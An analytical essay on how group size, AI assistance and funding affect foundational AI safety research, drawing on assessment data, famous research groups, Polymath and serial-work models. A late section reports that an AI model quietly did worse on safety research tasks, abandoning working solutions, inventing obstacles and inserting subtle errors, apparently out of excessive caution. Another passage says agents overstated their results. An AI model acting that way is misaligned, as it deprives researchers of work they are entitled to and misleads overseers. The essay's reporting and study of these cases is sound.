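The critical mass is half this upper limit. It is the group size at which an extra researcher would add about as much as they would to a group above the limit. Suppose, for illustration, that quality per head is 20 + 2N in groups of N people, up to 12, and stays at 44 in larger groups. An extra researcher then adds 44 to a large group. A ninth member raises the total strength of a group of eight from 8 × 36 = 288 to 9 × 38 = 342. The gain is 54, because the newcomer also improves the work of the other eight. A fifth member raises the strength of a group of four from 112 to 150, a gain of only 38. The gain is about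 the same as in a large group when the smaller group has six people, half of twelve.

In this sense, critical mass is a rule for allocating staff. A new researcher adds most to a group between critical mass and the upper limit, and adds less to a group below critical mass than to one above the upper limit. Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015) state in *Academic research groups* that no group is too small to do good research. Kenna and Berche also describe groups below critical mass as vulnerable to extinction, but this doesn't follow from the calculation, and their data come from a single assessment and don't track groups over time.

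### Thresholds for mathematics and physics

The panels sorted each group's research into five grades. Kenna and Berche gave world-leading work a weight of 1, internationally excellent work 3/7 and internationally recognised work 1/7, following the formula the English funding council used to distribute money. A group with 20 per cent of its work in the top grade, 50 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third would score about 46 out of 100. Kenna and Berche then plotted scores against group size and looked for the point where the slope of the line changes.

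| Subject | Groups | Critical mass | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 37 | 2 or fewer | 4 or fewer |
| Applied mathematics | 45 | 6.2 | 12.5 |
| Philosophy and theology | 80 | 9.5 | 19 |
| Physics | 42 | 12.7 | 25 |
| Computer science | 81 | 5.6, 16.3 or 24.6 | 11, 33 or 49 |

Kenna and Berche inferred the result for pure mathematics from the lack of a bend. Quality rose gently with size across the whole range, much as it did among large groups in applied mathematics. The smallest group had four members, so they concluded that any upper limit must be four or lower. This fits with pure mathematicians usually publishing alone or in pairs. Applied mathematics includes some theoretical physics, while the physics groups were mostly experimental.

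In computer science, three possible thresholds fitted the data about equally well. Kenna and Berche think the subject mixes several kinds of research, from formal theory to experiment, each with its own natural group size. The data may also be too noisy to locate a threshold.

Foundational AI safety research draws on most of these subjects, so no single threshold applies to it. MIRI had about seven researchers in 2016, which would have been a large group in pure mathematics, just above critical mass in applied mathematics and below it in philosophy.

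### Does size cause quality?

Good departments attract good people and more money, so quality may cause size rather than the reverse. Kenna and Berche accept that this happens but doubt that it is the main reason larger departments score higher. If it were, they argue, quality would keep rising with size until it reached the maximum score, and in most subjects it levels off much earlier. This rules out only the simplest version of the objection, because the levelling off could also occur if universities stopped expanding excellent departments once they had enough teachers.

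Italy is a useful comparison because its universities had less freedom to compete for talent. The state set salaries and teaching hours, and most funding did not depend on performance. *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity* (Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo, 2012) compared citations per researcher in 183 scientific fields at 77 Italian universities between 2004 and 2008. Size and productivity were linked in only 41 of the fields, including two of the nine in mathematics and computing and none of the eight in physics.

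Abramo and his co-authors then set aside fields where the strongest or least active researchers were concentrated in universities of a particular size. Productivity rose with size in 18 of the other 124 fields. Their test would find a difference in about 12 fields by chance, but chance differences should point in both directions, and all 18 pointed upwards. The test was also crude, because it only compared groups above and below the median size. If most of the benefit comes from the first few colleagues, as the researchers expected, many of the "small" groups may already have had it. Still, the weaker pattern in Italy suggests that part of the British one comes from strong departments recruiting strong people.

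The British scores may also favour large, well-known universities. In *Determinants of quality of research environment*, Pinar and Unlu (2020) studied the panels' grades for research environment in the next assessment, in 2014. After they controlled for staff numbers, research income and completed doctorates, members of the Russell Group, an association of 24 prominent universities, still scored higher in 14 of 36 subjects. Universities with a member on the judging panel also scored higher in four subjects. Prestigious universities may have real advantages that these controls missed, and the grades were for the environment rather than for papers. But if panels grade famous universities more generously, and those universities tend to have large departments, quality will appear to rise with size more steeply than it does.

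Citations don't settle the matter. In physics, Berche and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.48 between a group's quality, as assessed by expert panels, and its citation impact per head. The correlation between the two totals was 0.96, but each total is the per-head figure multiplied by the number of staff, so large groups score high on both. They conclude that citations are a poor substitute for expert judgement, but the weak per-head correlation could equally mean that the panels were wrong. Some citation measures also favour size directly. *Big fish and small ponds* (2022) argues this of the departmental h-index, which is the largest number n for which a department has n papers with at least n citations each.

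Kenna had a personal stake in the question. According to *Two cultures* (2020), his university, Coventry, entered seven applied mathematicians in 2008. Under his model, the next available researcher should go to a medium-sized group, and Coventry's was just inside that class.

He and Berche later concluded, in *Managing research quality* (2012), that the best size is slightly above the upper limit. Lancaster's physics group, for example, was rated highest and had 26 staff, while the largest, Cambridge's, had 141. They suspect that groups just above the limit are unusually cohesive. However, average scores vary more among smaller groups, so a group of 26 is more likely than one of 141 to come top or bottom by luck.

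### Seven famous groups

Assessment panels mostly grade ordinary good research, but Stefan Torges of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a research group and grant-maker in Berlin, studied what the most influential teams had in common. He chose seven groups that had opened new fields or changed society, and relied mainly on published histories of them.

| Group | Size | Known for | Who supported it |
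|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs | More than 3,000, in units of perhaps 2 to 5 | The transistor, information theory | AT&T, the American telephone monopoly |
| Los Alamos, 1943–1945 | About 3,500 by 1945 | The first atomic bombs | The US government |
| RAND Corporation | Small in its early days | Nuclear strategy, game theory | The US Air Force |
| Xerox PARC, computer science | Small enough for everyone to report to one manager | Personal computing | Xerox |
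| Skunk Works | Deliberately small | Spy planes and stealth aircraft | Lockheed and military contracts |
| Santa Fe Institute | Few permanent staff, many visitors | The study of complex systems | Grants, and visitors' own universities |
| Kahneman and Tversky | 2 | Biases in human judgement | Universities |

Torges guessed that the ideal team has fewer than 15 people, though he would not be very surprised if the true figure were about 100. He reasoned that people often have unusual ideas alone but improve them in discussion, and that they need to know their colleagues well before they will risk voicing a controversial view. As a team grows, this familiarity is harder to keep, and there are more sceptics to persuade.

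Torges did not derive his guess directly from the cases, which range from two people to thousands. He gave the most weight to the 2019 study by Wu, Wang and Evans on small teams and disruption, so his figure is not independent support for their conclusion. It is also less well supported if the effect is as small as later analyses found. His list mixes theory with engineering. Los Alamos and Skunk Works had to build things that would either work or fail, and Los Alamos needed thousands of people partly because it was building a weapon as well as calculating how one would behave.

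He also used a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. *Team-Level Predictors of Innovation at Work* (Hülsheger, Anderson and Salgado, 2009) combined 104 studies with about 50,000 participants, mostly in ordinary workplaces rather than research institutes. Team size had a correlation of 0.17 with innovation, but the true correlation seemed to vary between settings, from about −0.10 to 0.44.

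The average combines results for whole teams and for individual members, and these differ. In the 24 studies that measured innovation by the whole team, the correlation with team size was 0.26. In the two that measured innovation by individuals, it was −0.10, which is consistent with no effect. A team of twelve can have more new ideas than a team of six and still have fewer per person. The positive correlation is therefore not a reason for a funder to support one team of twelve instead of two teams of six.

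A shared vision, meaning clear goals to which the members feel committed, had a much higher correlation of 0.49. This is partly because in many studies team members both described the team's vision and rated its innovation. When someone else judged the innovation, the correlation fell to 0.39, and in two studies that used objective measures, such as counts of suggestions, it was only 0.18. Success may also make a team's goals seem clearer in retrospect. Even so, 0.39 is well above the 0.24 for team size when innovation was also judged independently. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center likewise credited their faster progress in 2025 to a more specific goal, while the team stayed about the same size.

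### Small units inside Bell Labs

The size of the group behind an advance depends on where one draws its boundary. Claude Shannon developed information theory at Bell Labs and was the only author of the 1948 paper that founded the field. One could therefore credit the advance to one person, a small research unit or an institution with thousands of staff.

The larger institution supported his work in several ways besides paying him. AT&T's monopoly gave its scientists secure funding for research with no immediate product. Managers recruited persistently from universities, and one wrote to the same scientist every year until he agreed to come. Even senior staff had to keep their doors open to colleagues with questions. Someone with an unusual problem could consult a specialist nearby without the specialist having to join the project. Other divisions turned promising results into equipment for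 the telephone network, so the basic researchers did not have to.

Xerox PARC had less visible help. Its computer science laboratory had candidates give a talk and answer hard questions from the whole team, and hired only those who won near-unanimous agreement. It could be this selective because ARPA, an American defence research agency, had spent years paying for computer scientists' doctorates. Alan Kay, one of PARC's leading researchers, described his colleagues as the first generation to grow up in the ARPA culture. The same laboratory, founded ten years earlier, would have had far fewer people to choose from.

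Even the headcount is uncertain at RAND and the Santa Fe Institute. Thirty-two Nobel laureates had some connection with RAND, but that number includes advisers and contractors, many of whom had their main jobs elsewhere. The Santa Fe Institute relied on visitors, who brought ideas from their own universities and took other ideas back. Counting only permanent staff would make its results look like the work of very few people.

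### The Institute for Advanced Study

The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton went furthest in freeing theorists from other duties. It gave eminent scholars a salary and a quiet place to work. The physicist Richard Feynman, who saw it in the 1940s, said its members had "no classes to teach, with no obligations whatsoever", and he thought some of them stopped having ideas (*The Dignified Professor*, Feynman and Leighton, 1985).

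Feynman's explanation was partly psychological. When research goes nowhere, as it does for everyone at times, a professor who teaches can still feel useful, but someone whose only job is to think may become guilty or depressed, which makes new ideas even less likely. He also thought the Institute's members had too little to react to, with no experimenters nearby who had puzzling results and no students asking basic questions that a researcher might have stopped asking.

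This is one visitor's impression, and he had no comparison group. The Institute chose people who were already famous, and many of them, like Einstein, had done their greatest work before they arrived. Most people selected at their peak will do less remarkable work afterwards, wherever they are. Torges thought the Institute might be an exception to his rule that influential groups need a shared vision, since it just gathered brilliant people and still seemed to produce many insights.

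Some of the best work at the Institute for Advanced Study did involve the outside contact that Feynman thought was missing. Chen Ning Yang was there in 1956 when he and Tsung-Dao Lee, of Columbia University, pointed out that nobody had tested whether the weak nuclear force is symmetric between left and right. They proposed experiments, and within months experimenters found that it is not. This was a team of two from two institutions, and they depended on people with laboratories to confirm their idea.

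If Feynman was right, a theory group of almost any size can be too isolated. Adding ten theorists with the same freedom and background would not give it students or experiments. An organisation of five could get some of the benefits of both by taking interns, teaching, or working with people who test its ideas.

### Polymath

The Polymath project took almost the opposite approach. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether large numbers of people could do mathematics together, and invited anyone to help solve an open problem. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) reports that the guidelines asked participants to post short, informal comments and respond quickly to one another's ideas, rather than divide the problem into parts and work separately.

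The first problem concerned the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which can be pictured in terms of noughts and crosses in many dimensions. Each cell of the board has a string of 1s, 2s and 3s as its label. A line consists of three cells that follow a pattern such as 1x3x, with x equal to 1, 2 and 3 in turn, which gives 1131, 1232 and 1333. The theorem implies that marking any fixed share of the cells, even one in a thousand, always completes a line if the board has enough dimensions. Mathematicians already had a proof, but it used advanced methods from another field, and Gowers wanted an elementary one.

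Participants posted many comments, ideas and observations within a day. They solved the problem in about six weeks and took closer to six months to write it up, according to *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), a retrospective on a later project.

Most of the text came from a few people, above all Gowers and Terence Tao, another leading mathematician who hosted part of the discussion. However, *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) reports that nearly every contributor added something that influenced the proof. *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (2021) similarly attributes 80 per cent of the work across the wider set of projects to a highly active elite. So the core of a "massive" collaboration was small, and openness brought it many suggestions and corrections from people nobody would have thought to hire.

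A large group was not obviously faster than individuals on an easier problem. The 27 participants in the Mini-Polymath 3 exercise took 74 minutes and 174 comments to solve a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad gives students working alone an average of 90 minutes per problem, although many fail to solve the hard ones. About a quarter of the comments were clarifications, cross-references or friendly remarks rather than mathematics.

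Polymath's eighth project built on a 2013 proof by Yitang Zhang that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. Polymath participants studied his argument and reduced that figure to 4,680. James Maynard, working separately, then found a different method that reduced it to 600, and he and the group together reached 246. The group was very good at improving a method once someone had found it, but both main new ideas came from individuals.

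Other Polymath projects began with similar enthusiasm and then stalled. Participants could not overcome the obstacles to their first ideas and lost interest. Because volunteers can leave whenever they like, a project is easy to start but hard to sustain through a year without results. Salaried researchers at MIRI or the Alignment Research Center could keep working through such a year.

### Successful groups and the rest

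Torges picked his groups because people told him they had been influential. He considered others, including the Institute for Advanced Study and the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, but left them out mainly because he lacked good accounts of how they worked internally. His sample therefore consists of groups that were both successful and well documented.

Suppose history records ten great advances by groups of 10 people and three by groups of 300. Small groups seem to have a clear advantage, but the table gives two possible histories that would each produce this record.

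| | Groups of 10 that tried | Groups of 300 that tried | People per success, small groups | People per success, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First history | 200 | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Second history | 2,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Small groups need a fifth as many people per success as large groups in the first history, and twice as many in the second. A reader who knows only the thirteen successes can't tell which history is true. In both, a given large group is more likely to succeed than a given small one, so someone deciding where to work and someone deciding what to fund could reasonably disagree about the best size.

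The British and Italian data avoid much of this problem because they include mediocre groups as well as excellent ones, but they leave out groups that closed before the assessment. The smallest British chemistry group in 2008 had ten people, and Kenna and Berche suspect that most smaller groups had already disappeared.

These successes show that one or two people can make a major theoretical advance, even within an organisation of thousands. They are much weaker evidence that a small organisation is enough by itself, because Shannon had Bell Labs around him, Yang had experimenters to test his idea, and Gowers could call on mathematicians who already had university salaries. Most foundational AI safety groups are small organisations without such a parent institution. A two-person unit at Bell Labs that lost its project would still have belonged to Bell Labs, but when MIRI's agent foundations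 team lost its place in 2024, its members had to look for grants and jobs.

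## When does adding researchers speed up theoretical work?

Extra researchers help only if the group can split the problem into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least make the same goods twice, but two research teams that write the same paper add only one paper's worth of knowledge. This difference is explained in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) by Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. In 2017 MIRI described its use of extra money as roughly linear in research staff, an assumption that would be more reasonable for a factory.

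### What extra people add

A larger group can try more approaches at once. Suppose each researcher tries a different approach, and each approach has a 5 per cent chance of working. Going from five researchers to 20 nearly triples the chance of at least one success, from 23 to 64 per cent. If each approach has only a 1 per cent chance, the same increase in researchers nearly quadruples the group's chance, from 4.9 to 18.2 per cent. Adding researchers therefore gives a larger proportional gain on long shots, which make up a lot of foundational work.

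However, the attempts have to be independent. If all 20 people learned the subject from the same agenda and rely on the same assumption, which has an even chance of being false, the group's chance of success can't exceed 50 per cent.

The benefit of adding a specialist is less predictable because it depends on which skills the group lacks. For example, the type theorist that MIRI wanted in 2015 might have sped up several colleagues' work. A smooth curve of output against headcount will therefore not describe this benefit well.

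Colleagues also find mistakes, which is especially useful in theoretical work because there may be no experiment to reveal them. If each reader has an even chance of spotting an error, four colleagues will catch it 94 per cent of the time, so going from four to 19 adds only about six percentage points. Subtler errors need more readers or different ones. For example, a group may prove a theorem correctly about a definition that doesn't capture what they care about, and colleagues who helped write the definition may be the least likely to notice.

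### What they cost

Adding researchers can speed up theoretical work only so much, because some steps have to wait for others. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and repeat. Theorists similarly need a definition before they can prove anything about it, and often discover from the proofs that they need a different definition.

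Researchers also duplicate each other's work. Suppose there are ten equally promising approaches and each person picks one at random. Five people will cover about four of the ten on average, and 20 people will cover about nine. Quadrupling the staff about doubles the number of approaches explored. A group that divides the approaches up in advance will cover more, but no more than ten.

Dividing up the work takes time too. A group of five has 10 possible pairs of colleagues, and a group of 20 has 190. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends one of them keeping up with each colleague:

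- In a group of five, each person has 36 hours left for research, or 180 hours in total.
- In a group of 20, each person has 21 hours left, or 420 hours in total.

Research time rises 2.3-fold, and a 21st person would add nothing, since 21 people with 20 hours each also have 420 hours in total. Most organisations avoid this by splitting into subgroups. Four subgroups of five, whose leaders talk to one another, have only 46 pairs to maintain. The drawback is that one subgroup may have an idea that another needs without either of them finding out.

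Finally, experienced researchers have to find and teach the newcomers. Suppose a group of five hires 15 people, and in the first year each newcomer does half a normal researcher's work and takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time. The newcomers do the work of 7.5 people and the original five have time to do the work of two, so output rises from 5 to 9.5. If the newcomers produce nothing original in their first year, output falls from 5 to 2. The second case may be more realistic in agent foundations, where a newcomer has to learn an unusual way of posing problems as well as the mathematics.

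### Growing from 5 to 20

Economists often summarise these effects with a single exponent applied to the number of staff. If the exponent is 0.5, quadrupling the staff doubles output and halves output per person. With this exponent, the sixth researcher adds about twice as much output as the twentieth.

A different calculation, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, treats serial work separately. If a share s of a five-person group's time goes on serial work, and the rest divides perfectly, then a group k times as large works faster by a factor of

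1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

With s = 0.6 and k = 4, the speedup is 1/(0.6 + 0.1), or 1.43. A project that would take five people ten years would take 20 people seven years, and no number of people could finish it in less than six.

| Serial share of the work | Speed-up with 20 people | Speed-up with unlimited people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | No limit |
| 10% | 3.08 | 10.00 |
| 30% | 2.11 | 3.33 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 1.67 |
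| 90% | 1.08 | 1.11 |

All these parameters are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for foundational AI safety. Samuel Kortum reported in 1993 that economic studies of how patents respond to research spending had mostly found powers between 0.1 and 0.6. At those values, quadrupling the research effort would multiply output by between 1.15 and 2.3. But theorists mostly produce definitions and proofs rather than the inventions that companies patent, and a patent count doesn't show how valuable each invention was.

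Economists also have to separate two causes of diminishing returns. Easy improvements run out, and researchers in larger teams hinder one another. Either or both could explain why Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Only the second cause is relevant to how many people to employ today. Trammell proposes isolating it by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents start to duplicate work. He thinks economists have barely studied the question.

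### How much alignment work is serial?

Nate Soares argued in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that time was scarcer than people for part of the alignment problem. In his toy model, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into separate five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If advanced AI is 26 years away, research that brings it forward by two years is fatal, because only 24 years remain for the 25-year pieces. This holds even if the research completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

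Soares was arguing against alignment research that also speeds up AI, but his model also applies to headcount. On his numbers, five people would need 200 years to do all the work, 20 would need 50, and 40 would need 25. Adding people beyond 40 would not bring the finishing date forward. Going from 5 to 20 people would make the work four times as fast because a group that small is still short of people for the parallel work. If the rest of the field did the 900 researcher-years of parallel work, a theory group would need only four people, each with 25 uninterrupted years, and a fifth would have nothing to do.

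Adding researchers to the four serial pieces could still help if nobody knows who will succeed. Forty theorists, with ten working independently on each piece, would be more likely to finish than four, though they would not finish sooner.

As a rule of thumb, Soares expects work to be more parallel the closer it is to observing how current systems behave, since many people can make observations at once. Work that needs new concepts is more serial. He thinks that in the worst case it has to wait for a new generation who grow up with a half-finished theory and are young enough to see the problem afresh. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, an online request for solutions, lists Einstein's theory of general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry among his examples of serial work.

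One commenter objected that Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering speeds up a lot when countries put many people on it in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, but that large numbers of engineers could help with implementation once someone has worked out how to do it in principle. This seems right about agent foundations, but it leaves open how much of alignment needs that kind of theory.

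Another commenter questioned whether alignment needs a complete theory. Researchers might develop rougher practical methods that work on present systems, then use those systems to help align slightly more capable ones. If so, most of the serial work is unnecessary. A related objection was that people reason badly from first principles and need experiments to correct them. On this view, a theorist who works alone for 25 years is quite likely to be working on the wrong problem.

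A third objection was that funders and managers can't reliably tell which work is serial. Someone may start a long theoretical project and learn from a colleague's quick experiment that its premise was false. In such cases, the parallel work has to come before the theoretical project, or at least run alongside it. ARC's experience partly fits this objection, because its theory gained a clearer direction only after the team adopted sampling as a benchmark.

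Soares also observed that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack": four times as many very good ones would not finish in a quarter of the time. In his experience, people with the vision to find a promising direction usually choose a new one and gain little from each other's programmes. His main example is Yudkowsky and Christiano. One reply was that a team's speed shouldn't be expected to rise in proportion to its size in any complicated project, so a failure to stack is little evidence about alignment in particular. Soares concluded that alignment needs a lot of time. If leading researchers do go in separate directions, there is also less reason to put them all in one organisation.

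### A larger group or a second one

The advantage of founding new groups over enlarging existing ones may be smaller than the square-root calculation implies. By that calculation, twenty people produce about 4.5 units (√20) in one group and about 8.9 (4 × √5) in four separate groups of five. The second figure is right only if returns diminish because of something inside each organisation, such as meetings or pressure to agree. If they diminish because the field has few promising approaches, four groups will run into the same limit, and may duplicate more work because they talk less. Each new organisation also needs someone to run it. If that takes one person in each group of five, only 16 of the 20 are left for research.

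Researchers may, however, benefit from talking less, as the philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in models published in 2007 and 2010. Each scientist in the models chooses between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. The scientists start with different opinions, use whichever method they think is better, and revise their opinions based on their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to.

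Suppose the new method is slightly better but, by chance, gives poor results at first. If everyone sees everyone else's results, they may all conclude that it is worse and stop using it, so no new evidence appears to correct them. If the scientists form a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results, the poor results spread more slowly, and somebody is more likely to keep testing the new method until its results improve. The ring took longer to reach agreement but agreed on the better method more often.

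Zollman's historical example is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer examined more than a thousand stomach samples and found no bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize.

Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that limiting communication in Zollman's model helps only when learning is hard, with few scientists, little data in each round and a small difference between the methods. Otherwise more communication is better. Zollman found that stubborn scientists also preserve variety, but that combining stubbornness with poor communication makes a community slow to learn. Foundational AI safety has few researchers and very little feedback, so early agreement may well be dangerous there. But the model assumes that scientists can count successes, and theorists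 often disagree about what would count as one.

A single institute can get some of the benefit of varied approaches by letting researchers follow their own judgement, as MIRI did with its mathematicians. But those researchers still share a director and a budget, so they can all lose their places at once, as MIRI's agent foundations team did, regardless of how varied its ideas were. The second research team that Soares proposed to donors in 2015 would have had the same weakness.

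Marius Hobbhahn argued for more AI safety organisations in 2023, shortly after founding Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He admitted that founding it made him biased. His main reason was that existing groups were growing too slowly to employ the good people who applied. He guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places, depending on whether one counted people who could contribute within a month or those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He based this on his impressions of Apollo's applicants and of people whom training programmes and other employers had turned down.

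Hobbhahn suggested starting with two to five people for half a year, to see whether they worked well together and could find an agenda. Funders could offer a group of up to five between $100,000 and $300,000 per person for about a year, or at most $1.5 million in total. If the group failed, its members would have learned something and could join another organisation. Hobbhahn also answered the objection that the field lacked agendas and mentors rather than organisations. He thought that people learn to lead research by doing it, and that a new group could begin by replicating or extending other people's work.

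This argument is good in machine learning, where Hobbhahn's applicants mostly wanted to work, but weaker in foundational theory, where MIRI and ARC both seem to have had more trouble finding suitable people than finding money. A new group that extends an existing agenda also lets more people contribute, but it doesn't add the independent direction that would justify a separate organisation.

Critics of rapid growth also feared that a bigger field would explore less. Experienced researchers had complained of having to deal with too many newcomers who had little background. Newcomers to alignment have no measure of success like a start-up's profit, so they may copy whatever established groups seem to approve of. One critic thought the field had gained many groups but almost no new agendas. The reply was that thousands of people in hundreds of small organisations would each still deal with only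 a few colleagues. This answers the experienced researchers' complaint but not the concern about copying. The choice between founding a second group and enlarging the first seems to depend on whether someone with a different idea and the ability to lead is available, and perhaps also on how likely either group's agenda is to matter.

### Proofs from AI systems

A small group can now also get more work done by using AI models. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *New Math from OpenAI*, published by Zvi Mowshowitz that month, reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it made progress on about 9 per cent of them. No theory group could hire enough mathematicians to make serious attempts on thousands of problems, and human experts had already failed to solve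 many of these.

Someone still has to read the results, and one person spending a day on each paper would need about three years. Computers can do part of the checking. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45 per cent of the papers came with code for a proof checker. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but a safety researcher still has to judge whether an "agent" in the theorem resembles the systems that companies are building.

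Physics offers an example of a theorist dividing the work with a model. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, wanted to extend a 1998 method for describing certain particles on a grid of points without breaking a basic symmetry. *AI and Chiral Fermions* (2026) recounts how Craig chose the problem and proposed a strategy, then revised it over several rounds with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts. Astra led the proof and ran checks on it, some with a proof checker. Craig had apparently never published on this kind of theory. An organisation that would once have needed to hire a mathematician, or persuade one to collaborate, might now need only the researcher who poses the question.

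Foundational safety groups have published very little about their own use of AI. ARC plans to automate more of its technical work. A model could work on special cases of the matching sampling principle today, but other parts of ARC's agenda would be harder to automate because someone first has to decide what would count as a solution, as with logical uncertainty in 2014.

Suppose a theorist spends 40 per cent of the time on proofs and code and 60 per cent on deciding what to prove. If AI cut the time for proofs and code to zero, the theorist would work 1.67 times as fast, the same limit the earlier table gives for unlimited extra staff. The true gain could be larger because faster proofs can also help the theorist decide what to prove. For example, a theorist who learns in an afternoon that a definition leads to a contradiction can try another the same day.

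### Choosing what to work on

AI systems are also improving at research decisions, at least when someone else has set the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended machine learning tasks. The model or expert designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one processor and could run only one experiment at a time. At least two experts tried each task, and the best expert attempt was the benchmark.

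The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as this benchmark, so it reached a comparable score in less than half the processor time. Each of its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The model saved serial time, which adding people usually can't do. More processors allow more experiments in each round, but choosing better experiments reduces the number of rounds needed. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

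None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. But none of the experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may not have required invention. The models also had a clear score to improve. When the researchers hid this score on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The study did not test whether models can choose problems worth solving.

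In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested invention more directly by asking two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method.

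Open-ended questions were harder still. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a trial in which agents had six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both attempts. The agents proposed some impressive directions but quickly dropped them based on poor data, gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, and never fundamentally changed course. These habits would be especially damaging in foundational research, where the first several approaches usually fail.

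In August 2026, Anthropic published TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for empirical safety studies. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for a human researcher. Researchers therefore disagree with each other quite often, and they would probably disagree more about theory.

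OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey of the company's researchers in which the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months to keep the best coding agents. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that OpenAI's specialists still credited people with most of the key ideas behind the company's recent models. One specialist believed he was better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

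Agents cost money too. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. Five theorists who used as much would spend $3 million a year, more than twice ARC's total spending in 2022. Proofs probably need far less computing than training experiments, so a theory group's bill should be smaller.

A thousand copies of a model are also less useful than a thousand different colleagues. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share records instantly. But the copies have the same blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. For a small group, AI is therefore a better substitute for another mathematician with similar training than for a colleague who thinks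 the group's research agenda is mistaken.

### Unreliable help with safety research

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had been doing worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had noticed it abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, published by IT之家, OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation. One version in each pair looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

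Excessive caution is the simplest explanation. The gap almost disappeared when OpenAI excluded every attempt in which the model's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, and it grew by half when the model was told to be careful. Many of the affected requests, such as training a model to evade monitoring, look dangerous out of context. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives the model never wrote down.

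A request to prove a theorem about decision theory seems less likely to raise such doubts, but nobody has published a test of this. In one informal report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), a MIRI employee who makes videos about AI risk found that Astra put subtle mistakes into MIRI's videos but not into those for a youth arts charity. Claude handled the same kind of work without trouble.

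If an AI model quietly does poor work, the harm to a theory group would depend on what the group used it for. A proof checker will reject a bad proof, and the group loses some time. But researchers have no comparable check on a model's assessment that a new line of research looks unpromising, so they may drop a good idea without ever learning that the assessment was wrong. A group of five that relies on AI for its first opinion of every idea would be more exposed to this than a group with enough people to pursue a few ideas that the model had rated poorly.

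## How do funders shape what foundational researchers study?

Researchers can rarely keep working on an idea that nobody will fund, though they can continue with one that a colleague or an AI model has rated poorly. Funders influence theorists through which agendas they support and for how long, whose opinion they ask, and what they expect to see before they renew a grant. They seldom tell theorists what to prove. Funding also shapes research through hiring, because a group with new money tends to hire the kind of people who are available. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI are an unusually well-documented example, since Open Philanthropy explained the early ones at length.

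### The 2016 review

In 2015, only about a tenth of MIRI's revenue came from grants. The next year, Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It based its decision largely on a review of five HRAD papers and results. It asked for a selection that favoured work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what one more recruit was likely to add.

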